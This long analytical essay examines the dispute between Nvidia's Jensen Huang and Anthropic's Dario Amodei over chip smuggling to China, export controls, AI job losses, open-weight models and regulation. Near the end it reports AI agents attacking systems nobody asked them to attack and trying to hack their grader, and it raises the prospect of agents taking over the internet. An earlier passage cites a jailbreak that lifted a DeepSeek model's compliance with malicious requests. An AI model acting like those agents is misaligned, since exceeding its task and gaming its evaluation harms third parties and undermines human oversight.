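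The government's timeline makes the July 2025 denial look worse than the one in May. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Huang has since said that Nvidia staff who inspected Megaspeed's data centres had the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". A customer might hide boxes for other reasons, so this didn't prove smuggling. But by July Nvidia had seen enough to drop a large customer, and it could at least have said that it was looking into a possible case.

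Huang may also have known more in May than he let on. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he told senators that he first learned in 2024 of the government's investigation of Megaspeed.

Congress questioned Huang twice in the first week of December 2026, after news reports that he had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials suspect the executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. On 1 December, Huang told two House committees in a written statement that "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". After about eleven hours of closed-door questioning, the Democrat Gregory Meeks said Huang now accepted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

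His written statement for the Senate Banking Committee two days later was more careful. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, wrote, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, points out that the first version was about what Megaspeed did, while the second is only about what Huang believed, so proof of diversion would not contradict the second. Huang had also told the House he believed Nvidia had complied with all applicable export control laws, but he left that sentence out of his Senate statement.

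At the public hearing on 3 December, he told the committee's chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR describes this as his first public acknowledgement.

Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying when he said there was no evidence of chip diversion. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as replying, "It was not a lie," and "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China." This answer covered only Megaspeed, but in May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of "any AI chip diversion", and by then newspapers had interviewed dozens of dealers. He could have been sincere about Megaspeed and still been wrong that there was no evidence.

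### How good is Nvidia's defence?

Huang argues that Nvidia follows the export rules, does not sell restricted chips to customers it believes are diverting them, and cannot control what happens to every machine afterwards. This is a good argument in the Supermicro case. Nvidia supplied an established American manufacturer, the alleged scheme then ran through a front company and brokers, and none of the defendants is from Nvidia.

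The government's failure to warn Nvidia about Megaspeed also supports the company's case. The Commerce Department can require a licence for sales to a named customer by sending the seller an "is informed" letter. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed, and that Megaspeed was not on the Entity List when Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. If so, Nvidia acted more than a year before the government did. Meeks, who was critical of Huang, also asked why the administration had not told Nvidia about its concerns. But Nvidia imposed its "voluntary" block only after investigators had asked for its sales records.

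Nvidia's defence is weaker in the case of Megaspeed, because press reports suggest that Nvidia supplied the company directly as well as through a server maker. This makes it harder to blame resale by unknown middlemen, and the quality of Nvidia's own checks matters more. The Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee said that Huang could not recall, or did not know, what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed, how many chips it had sold the company or why it had stopped. Two days later he gave the Senate a reason for stopping. Nvidia has delayed its quarterly report to investors while it examines possible export control violations.

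Nvidia was right about the stories of the lobsters and the false belly, and that couriers could not account for a large trade. The six chips carried by a college student equal about two of the 280,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's list. Nvidia also had a point about the cost and inconvenience of smuggled systems, since buyers pay well above the normal price and get no support.

Nvidia was wrong to infer from this that the trade had to be small. Huang argued that a two-ton rack doesn't fit in a backpack, but in the alleged Supermicro scheme, a company ordered complete servers, brokers forwarded them as freight, and the conspirators left replicas behind for the inspectors. The cost didn't deter buyers either. Many could not legally get anything as good, and the Financial Times found them paying for whole racks.

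Huang also argued in May 2025 that customers "monitor themselves very carefully". Nvidia now acts on the assumption that some of them won't. On 30 November 2026, three days before the Senate hearing, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States whose main business is renting out AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies a chip's identity and location for government audits. Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. It is also hiring a chief compliance officer and has created a national security team, whose head reports to Huang.

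Fleet Intelligence could expose the trick that prosecutors describe, because an empty replica has no chip to identify. But it covered just over 100,000 chips when Nvidia made the announcement. Epoch's figures imply that the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, so even if all the covered chips were Blackwells, they would be roughly 1% of that. The new requirement applies to cloud companies, so a front company that buys servers from a manufacturer and ships them on, as the Japanese one allegedly did, might never have to install the tool.

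## Would selling AI chips to China help or harm the United States?

Stopping smugglers is worthwhile only if keeping AI chips out of China benefits the United States. Amodei and Huang both want America to lead in AI and think China has excellent engineers. They disagree about what China would do with or without more American chips.

### Amodei's case against selling

Amodei (2025) made the argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 after DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones in some respects and cost less to train. He disagreed with the many commentators who took these models as proof that export controls had failed.

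Amodei started from the fairly predictable link between training compute and capability. Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, by his guess about fourfold each year. Developers use the savings to train more capable models, so demand for chips keeps growing. He thought DeepSeek's low costs were roughly in line with this trend, and noted that the company reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips.

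He expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, he thought both countries would have such systems; otherwise only the United States and its allies would, at least for a while. Because AI can speed up AI research, he thought a temporary lead might turn into a lasting one.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that frontier AI requires energy, talent and compute, and that China lags only in compute (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). In 2024 China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, over ten times as much as the United States, and it trains far more scientists and engineers. Washington can't do much about either, but it and its allies can decide who gets the best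 chips and the machines that make them. Chhabra therefore called these chips and machines the most significant factor that America controls. He asked the government not to allow sales of the H200, but it allowed them within weeks.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, describes the harm the company expects if China catches up. Repression has always needed people to carry it out, and capable AI could replace many of them. The Chinese military is already buying commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic also argues that a close race would push developers in both countries to release models without proper safety testing. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by last year. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests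 when testers used a common trick for getting around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

The argument about safety tests is the weakest of these. A longer lead over China would give American developers one less reason to rush, but they also race each other, and OpenAI and Google would be no less of a threat to Anthropic's business.

Amodei made his best-known statement on the subject at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, when he called the H200 decision "crazy" and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026)).

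A warhead is a poor comparison in one respect, because it is a finished weapon with a single use, while most AI chips do civilian work and a few thousand more of them would change little. Equipment for enriching uranium would be a closer match, since it has civilian uses and becomes dangerous in quantity. The comparison also depends on AI soon becoming a decisive weapon, which is a large part of what Amodei has to show.

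Nvidia regularly responds to such warnings by saying that China will build its own alternatives if the ban stays, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026). That doesn't refute the comparison to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. North Korea built its own despite decades of restrictions, and few people conclude that someone should have sold it the weapons. Amodei is arguing for delay, and he said at Davos that America was "many years ahead" in making chips.

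### Huang's case for selling

Huang first claims that China will have advanced AI whatever Washington does. Nvidia had already said that half of the world's AI researchers were Chinese. In November 2025 Huang told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, citing its cheap energy and lighter regulation. He softened the remark within hours.

Huang argues that if Chinese developers can't buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei. Huawei would then gain revenue, experience of producing at scale, and programmers. Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system, and moving it to another company's chips takes time and money. Developers who make that move have less reason to return to Nvidia. AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) quotes Huang as saying on a May 2025 earnings call that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from US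 competition" strengthened them abroad and weakened America.

Finally, Huang said in his prepared remarks for two House committees on 1 December 2026 that restrictions could leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to develop its technologies and standards, which it could then sell to the rest of the world. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said, referring to the mobile-network equipment that Huawei sells around the world and that no large American company makes (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026)).

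Huang told the House committees that national security required some boundaries on what Nvidia sells to China. In his Senate statement two days later, he left out Huawei and 5G but still said America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. He thereby concedes a good deal to Amodei, because there would be no point in America having more and better chips if they made little difference to who leads. The two men disagree about selling China chips like the H200, which are a generation or more behind the best but better than anything China makes.

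To argue that chip sales make America safer on balance, Huang needs some idea of how much they add to China's military power, and he has not offered one. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a hostile summary by the committee's Republican majority, reports that he said he was not aware that the Chinese military used Nvidia chips and would defer to the government on such questions.

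### Would a ban help Huawei?

Anthropic has published two comparisons of Chinese and American chip production that are hard to reconcile. Chhabra told the Senate that the best American chips were around four times more capable than China's best, and that American companies probably produced a hundred times as many. He cited testimony by two officials who administer the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS. By his figures, China's production of computing power would be about 0.25% of America's.

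In the May 2026 paper, Anthropic quotes a much higher figure from an outside analysis of the two companies' product plans. The analysis puts Huawei's output, measured in total processing performance, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra counted all American designs, not just Nvidia's, but that can't explain a sixteenfold difference. If Huawei's chips are a quarter as good and its total output is 4% of Nvidia's, Nvidia makes about six times as many chips as Huawei, rather than a hundred times as many.

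The 4% figure is better because it rests on specific products, but companies can miss their targets, and Anthropic had a reason to choose an analysis that makes the controls look effective. A falling share also doesn't necessarily mean falling production. If Nvidia's output tripled in 2027 and Huawei's share halved, Huawei would still make 50% more than the year before.

Even so, Huawei's output is small enough that American sales would matter a great deal. Just 4% of Nvidia's 2026 production would match everything Huawei makes.

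Those sales would hurt Huawei much less if it is short of chips rather than customers, because a protected market mainly helps a company that needs customers. The evidence mostly suggests that Huawei can't make enough chips for the customers it has. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and Chinese factories cannot legally buy them. China also can't yet produce high-bandwidth memory in large quantities.

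As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, each Nvidia chip sold in China frees a Huawei chip for a customer abroad without losing Huawei a sale. This is the opposite of what Huang predicts for the rest of the world. In the worse of the two futures that Anthropic imagines for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba data centres have spread through poorer countries because American chips cover demand inside China.

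Huang's argument is stronger over the longer term. Customers with no alternative will put up with immature software and help fix it, and their money pays for new factories. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its big chip programmes, including Made in China 2025, years before the controls. The controls therefore didn't start the effort, but they could have made it more urgent, and Chinese companies that used to prefer Nvidia now have a reason to help Huawei succeed. The strongest answer to this worry is to restrict chipmaking machines as well, since money and loyal customers are of limited use to a chipmaker without equipment. Chhabra called these machines America's most durable leverage, because a country can smuggle or stockpile chips but reproducing the machines is much harder. He also admitted that the existing restrictions on them had large loopholes.

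Huang's argument was partly tested in 2026, when Washington licensed sales of the H200 to China. H200 shipments there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending 26 July. Nvidia reported that Chinese restrictions had stopped it from selling everything its licences covered, and it took a $0.4 billion charge on the H200 in the first half of its financial year, according to EconoTimes. In November it stopped shipping the chip to China.

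So Beijing gave Huawei a protected market at a time when Washington did not. This weakens Huang's argument that American policy kept Nvidia out. It also slightly weakens Amodei's comparison of the sales to arming North Korea, because the sales were small. But Beijing controlled the size of the danger. If Washington permits sales and China decides how many chips to accept, China can buy enough to cover its shortages and cut back whenever Huawei can supply more.

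Chhabra thinks this happened with 5G. He says foreign suppliers filled the gaps in Chinese technology until Chinese companies could compete, and subsidies and coercion then drove competitors out. Huang draws the opposite lesson from the same history. The dates support Chhabra. Huawei was already the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment when the United States cut off its American supplies in 2019, so restrictions on sales to China can't have caused America's loss in 5G. But neither lesson applies easily to AI chips, because the United States had no leading company in 5G equipment, and in AI chips it has Nvidia.

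### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most capable public models in late 2026 are American. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind. In May, Anthropic estimated that American models led by "at least several months", though it called the estimate uncertain. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers, so it isn't a neutral judge. Comparing public models may understate the lead, because American companies hold back some of their best work. Anthropic, for example, had released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners.

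A gap of months, four years after the first controls, looks like good evidence for Huang's position. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) made the argument early. It suggested that the controls might even be speeding China up by forcing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently.

Anthropic argues that more efficient methods let developers do more with their chips but don't replace them. A developer with ten times as many chips can apply the same method with ten times the computing power, and can run more experiments to find the next method. DeepSeek published many of its techniques, so its American competitors could adopt them.

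The other answer is that Chinese developers have not really had to do without American technology. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips and legally imported H20s together made up more than two-fifths of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server and cooling. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the data behind the claim, but they also cite public trade statistics. By value, China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. Some of that gap is normal, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, and many of the servers are not AI servers. But servers arriving through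 Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and only AI servers are that expensive.

Chinese developers also use chips in foreign data centres, and they copy American models through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers.

These are real reasons why the gap between models understates what a working ban could do. They also make Anthropic's theory hard to test, because Anthropic can credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind and blame smuggling and distillation if they keep up. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a response to the May paper, accuses the company of unquestioned belief and "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence". That is too harsh, because Anthropic concedes China's strengths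 in talent, energy and data and replies to two of the main objections. But it never estimates how much of China's progress came from distillation, and without that estimate nobody can say how far Chinese models would fall behind if distillation stopped.

Anthropic says that closing the loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. We can roughly check this against its own figures. The paper quotes a study's estimate that America will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens the rules. Anthropic said in 2025 that American developers were increasing their training compute fivefold each year, and Amodei guessed that better methods added another fourfold gain. Multiplying the two gives growth in effective compute of about twentyfold a year.

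At that speed, a country with one-eleventh of the compute is only about ten months behind, because 20 to the power of 0.8 is roughly 11. This assumes that Chinese developers learn every new method as soon as American ones do. If they learned each method a year late, the gap would be about 15 months. To get a 24-month lead from chips alone, America would need 400 times as much compute as China. Anthropic's range is therefore possible, but probably not through chip controls alone, which helps explain why the company also wants action against distillation.

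Chinese executives say they need the chips. Amodei said at Davos that they blame the embargo for holding them back. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said the effect of getting restricted American chips would be "huge, really huge" and rejected the idea that imports would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. Executives who are short of chips have an interest in saying so, and they can use a shortage to excuse a disappointing model. But the remark about self-sufficiency counts against Huang's view that imports would weaken China's own industry.

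Anthropic says that those in China who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media, and it suspects them of trying to influence Washington. The state-run Global Times made this claim on 2 December in *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss* (2026), which said that nothing Washington decided about Huang would affect the accelerating pace of Chinese technology.

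### How soon will AI be decisive?

Even if both companies accepted all these figures, they could still disagree, because selling chips would help Chinese developers now, while any damage to Huawei would come later. How to weigh these effects depends on when AI will matter most.

Chhabra told the Senate that powerful AI would arrive during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. If he is right, even a one-year lead in 2028 could matter much more than Huawei's strength in 2035. Amodei can therefore accept Huang's point about China's ambitions without weakening his own argument. "They are determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another," he wrote in January 2026, in a passage that AsiaOne quotes. He added that this would take many years, and that American chips would give China a big boost in the meantime.

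Huang's argument depends on a longer timescale, because programmers' habits, technical standards and factories take about a decade to develop. If AI spreads gradually, as electricity and the internet did, a months-long lead in 2028 will fade, and it will matter more whose chips fill the world's data centres over the next 20 years.

Mythos Preview is Anthropic's best evidence that a short lead is already valuable. The model can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks without human help. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. A lead of a few months would have been enough. But much of the advantage disappears once defenders have fixed the bugs, so the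 example is better evidence that a lead is valuable than that it can be permanent. Amodei's argument for a permanent lead depends on AI speeding up AI research so much that the country behind can never catch up. The gap has remained a matter of months, which doesn't yet show that happening.

### Does dependence give America influence?

Huang also assumes that China would be easier to influence if it relied on American chips. The investor Louis-Vincent Gave compared the strategy to a drug dealer's, in which Nvidia would "hook" China and America would then have power over it. Amodei replies that China can't be hooked. Chhabra agrees, and points to a Chinese policy called "dual circulation", which he describes as making China independent of the world while the world comes to depend on China.

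Dependence can give a supplier power, as China has shown with rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. Chhabra himself complained that Beijing decides who may buy them. That worked because buyers had let their dependence grow for years without preparing for a cut-off, whereas China has been preparing for one. Washington's restriction of the H20 in April 2025 showed Chinese buyers that the supply could stop overnight, and Beijing's limits on the H200 suggest that it took the warning seriously. Huang's public explanations of the plan don't help. Global Times complained of his "zero-sum mindset" and said his basic aims were much the same as those of the lawmakers who want to punish him.

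This kind of influence is also hard to use. Chips Nvidia has already delivered keep working for years, so the United States could threaten only to withhold future chips. Carrying out that threat would mean stopping sales, which Huang himself argues makes Huawei stronger.

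## What did Huang say about Amodei's warnings, and was it a fair account of them?

Four weeks after the argument over chips began, Amodei started another over jobs. On 28 May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) published an interview in which he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Huang gave his opinion of the forecast in Paris two weeks later.

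### What Amodei forecast

Amodei was describing what could happen if nobody reacted. In the sequence Axios lays out, AI companies keep improving their models, the government neither regulates them nor warns the public, and most people pay no attention until employers suddenly start replacing staff. Amodei thought people could still change the outcome, and compared AI to a train that nobody can stop but someone could steer "10 degrees in a different direction".

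Amodei was also less certain than his numbers suggest. On the *Big Technology Podcast* two months later, he gave a 20% to 25% chance that models would stop improving within the next two years, and said his warnings would look "totally silly" if that happened, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025).

"The first step is warn," Amodei told Axios. Anthropic had begun publishing an index of how people in different occupations use Claude, and he hoped other AI companies would share similar data. Axios also listed ideas it had collected from Anthropic and others, including retraining, better briefings for Congress and help for workers who want to use AI in their current jobs. Amodei also expected taxes "on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies". He suggested a "token tax", in which the government would take perhaps 3% of what companies earn when people use their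 models and redistribute it. He pointed out that this wasn't in his economic interest. Anthropic's revenue that summer was running at about $4.5 billion a year, so the tax would have cost it roughly $135 million a year.

### What Huang said in Paris

At a press briefing on 11 June, during the VivaTech trade show, Huang answered a question about the forecast. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his answer. Huang attributed three views to Amodei: that AI is "so scary that only they [Anthropic] should do it", that it is so expensive that nobody else should, and that it is so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs. Huang added that the power of AI "explains why they should be the only company building it".

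Huang argued that developers who want AI to be safe should work in the open, where outsiders can find faults that the developers miss or hide. "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe," he said.

On jobs, Huang accepted that AI would make some obsolete but expected it to create many others, because companies that become more productive hire more people. But companies need more staff only if their sales grow faster than their output per employee. Amodei's forecast was also mainly about entry-level workers, and a company can add staff overall while hiring fewer of them.

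An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI. He had called for a national transparency standard for all AI developers, including Anthropic, and he stood by his concerns about entry-level jobs.

Amodei was much angrier when he answered for himself. The podcast's host, Alex Kantrowitz, told him that people like Huang say he thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry. "That's the most outrageous lie I've ever heard," Amodei said, and he later called it a "bad faith distortion". Huang had said in Paris that Amodei wanted Anthropic to be the only company building AI, which is much the same as accusing him of wanting control, though not in those words.

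### Did Amodei hold those views?

Amodei's strategy for Anthropic makes little sense if he wants it to be the only developer. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice and its competitors come under pressure to copy it. His main example is the responsible scaling policy, a set of public commitments to take stricter precautions as models become more capable. Anthropic published the first one and encouraged other companies to write their own. In January 2026 he also named AI companies as a source of danger, ranking them just behind authoritarian governments. He admitted that this was "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to say, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

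Huang's version has some basis. Amodei said he had started a company because the leaders he had worked for were not sincere about their mission, and Kantrowitz took this to mean OpenAI. A person who distrusts his rivals and then builds the same technology presumably thinks the world is better off with his company near the front, but that is a much weaker view than thinking it should be there alone.

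More direct, though second-hand, evidence appeared in August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him Amodei had said that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Amodei responded on X. Even if the quotation is accurate, it is a boast about how much Anthropic might grow. It was Baker who interpreted it to mean that Anthropic and the US government would decide who gets access to powerful AI.

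Amodei does think frontier AI is expensive. In January 2025 he expected the most advanced systems to need millions of chips. Two million H100s would cost about $47 billion at the price Anthropic gave, which few companies can pay. But he did not conclude that companies with less money should stay out. He told Kantrowitz that Anthropic, which had raised a little under $20 billion, could compete with companies spending $100 billion because its staff got more out of each dollar. He was promoting his own company, but the same reasoning would apply to any skilled newcomer with less money.

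Huang exaggerated Amodei's warning about jobs. At 20% unemployment, the worst figure Amodei gave Axios, four out of five people in the labour force would still be working. Amodei's longer-term expectations are closer to what Huang described. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that there was a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job losses, and that a large part of the workforce might need long-term income support. He also discussed a world in which AI is better than everyone at everything, though he was optimistic that people could still live with purpose.

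By then Amodei had softened his public message, according to *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). That statement is relevant to the accuracy of Amodei's forecast but doesn't show whether Huang reported it fairly.

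Huang's account of Amodei's warnings was an unfair caricature. Amodei did say that AI was dangerous, expensive and powerful, but Huang also attributed to him the conclusion that only Anthropic should build it, and offered no quotation to support this. Calling the account a lie is probably too strong, since Huang may well have believed he was describing Amodei's real motive.

Huang's remark about the dark room was fairer. Anthropic publishes much of its safety research, including its work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. But it keeps its models' weights and many of its methods private. When Kantrowitz asked why Claude was so good at writing software, Amodei said the company did not talk about that externally. Outsiders therefore have to take some of what Anthropic says about its models on trust.

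### The charge of regulatory capture

Nvidia went further in its response to the podcast than in its "tall tales" statement, now saying openly that Anthropic wanted rules that would hold back its competitors. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" and said this would make AI less safe and less democratic.

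The accusation did not fit what Anthropic asked for in 2025. Anthropic supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. A company that publishes its models' weights can do all of this as easily as one that keeps them private. The AI Diffusion Rule, which Anthropic had wanted the government to keep and tighten, was stricter on closed models, because it exempted open-weight models from its limits on exporting weights.

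Amodei had given Nvidia some reason for suspicion by calling open source a "red herring" on the podcast. He meant that ordinary open-source software consists of code that a programmer can read, while a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. This is true, but openness still matters because researchers can modify an open-weight model and experiment on its internal workings, which they cannot do with a model they reach only through a company's website.

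Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, argue that rules meant to make AI safer can entrench the largest companies by making it harder for others to release models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). This is a better version of the charge because it doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. A company can benefit from such a rule even if it proposed the rule for honest reasons.

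The simplest way for this to happen is through costs. If testing a model costs $5 million, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but one with $20 million would lose a quarter of its revenue.

A system Amodei proposed in June 2026 could limit this problem but also create another. He based it on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Independent testers would check every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block models that posed unacceptable risks. Most small developers would fall below the threshold and pay nothing.

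Above the threshold, however, parts of the plan suit closed models much better than open-weight ones. Amodei wanted the government to be able to reverse a release as well as block it. Anthropic can withdraw Claude from its customers in minutes, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A cautious regulator would therefore want more certainty before approving an open-weight model. Amodei also wanted developers of advanced models to protect their weights from theft, and it is unclear how a company that gives its weights away could do that. The plan would burden open-weight models most, just as they became good enough to compete with Claude.

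This doesn't make the plan bad. Open-weight models would face more obstacles partly because a mistake with them can't be undone, and it would be strange for a safety rule to ignore that. Anthropic would also be among the first companies that had to comply. In Massachusetts it endorsed a bill that required independent tests every six months and allowed the state's attorney general to sue developers, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. A rich company may accept costs that hurt its rivals more, so Anthropic's willingness to accept them doesn't prove that its motives are pure. But the strong version of the charge is about the rule's effects, whatever Anthropic's motives. Judging it requires comparing the harm a rule prevents with the competition it removes, and neither Nvidia nor Anthropic has offered that comparison.

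### Open-weight models in July 2026

The argument about open models became urgent when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. The White House's top science official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology and said it had probably used Nvidia chips to do so. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

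In an interview with Axios (2026) that week, Huang said it was "complete nonsense" that AI would be the end of humanity or destroy half of American jobs. He also said that some companies hoped the government would help by "creating regulations to their advantage". He named nobody, but Amodei was the obvious target. If he was, Huang had again changed Amodei's claim, which was about half of entry-level white-collar jobs, not half of all jobs. Amodei believes AI could endanger humanity, but he more or less agrees with Huang that doom is not certain. He had told Kantrowitz that the arguments of people who say AI cannot be made safe were "gobbledygook".

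Huang had been milder in March. Asked how Anthropic could have better handled a quarrel with the Pentagon, he praised the wish to warn people about AI but added, "Warning is good, scaring is less good," according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026). This criticism is more reasonable than the one he made in Paris because it concerns the effect of Amodei's words rather than his motives.

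Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Huang and others published on 24 July, makes the case for openness far better than his interviews do. Its signatories argue that start-ups, universities and hospitals can build on an open model without paying frontier prices or depending on one supplier. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified copies are hard to trace. But they point out that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them means one failure can do enormous damage. They add that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability to find the weaknesses first.

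PPC Land counts 77 organisations that signed. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He didn't think a ban on American companies using Chinese models would help, because it wouldn't apply to terrorists or hostile armies. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect American developers from competition, but said that had never been his goal.

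He asked for three other things: no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He differed less from the signatories than the headlines suggested. They also wanted legal action against unlawful copying, as long as it left ordinary distillation alone. He disagreed with them on whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared it would help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

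Both sides can be right about different dangers. A software company can often fix a weakness within days of finding it, so defenders gain from having good models early, but people can't be made immune to a disease that quickly. The letter's signatories deal mostly with cybersecurity, where their argument is strongest, and Amodei chose the example that best supports his.

He wanted testing to settle the matter, but open and closed models could get very different results on the same test. A closed model capable of explaining how to make a virus may pass because its developer blocks such requests. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove those blocks, so a serious test would have to evaluate the model without them. Unless developers find safeguards that survive modification, mandatory testing could keep the most capable open-weight models off the market without a law banning them.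 Amodei mentioned research, some of it by Anthropic, that might provide such safeguards, but he did not say what should happen if it fails.

### The slowdown and the case against new laws

In the 2025 podcast, Amodei had complained about people who said, "This guy's a doomer, he wants to slow things down." On 12 September 2026 he called for a slowdown himself. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had started to speed up its own development, and a group of AI agents had recently attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

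Amodei had changed his policy, but this did not quite contradict what he had said earlier. He had told Kantrowitz that he would want to "slow down a lot" if models got a few years ahead of the methods for controlling them. By September he thought that condition was near enough to being met that he should act.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Developers in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits on how fast they improve their models. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei admitted that some of the cooperation between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and a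 joint slowdown could look like such an agreement.

Amodei and Huang both spoke on 15 September at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, and *AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법* (정, 2026) reports their arguments. Amodei said that pacing AI development did not mean stopping it, and that business would still have plenty of room to grow because today's uses capture only 5% to 10% of AI's potential value. Huang called safety the top priority but described it as an engineering problem that good testing can manage.

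Huang told the audience, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," according to The Next Web's *We don’t need any new laws* (2026). His position would also rule out a law allowing developers to slow down together, if they needed one. He said companies could set their own pace until they had a product they were confident in, and should not release a product if they doubted its safety. He argued that market forces would take care of the rest, according to 财联社's *AI安全之争愈演愈烈，黄仁勋：无需任何新法律* (2026, in Chinese). The day before, President Trump had called Huang during a public appearance, and the two had agreed that people were exaggerating the threat from AI.

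Companies lose business when their products disappoint buyers, but this market pressure is much worse at preventing harm to everyone else. A hospital that loses its records in an AI-assisted attack may never have been a customer of the company whose model the attacker used. Huang's advice not to release an unsafe product also assumes that the danger begins with the release. But the agents that alarmed Amodei were apparently working on a graded task, which suggests that their behavior occurred in a test rather than in a product on sale.

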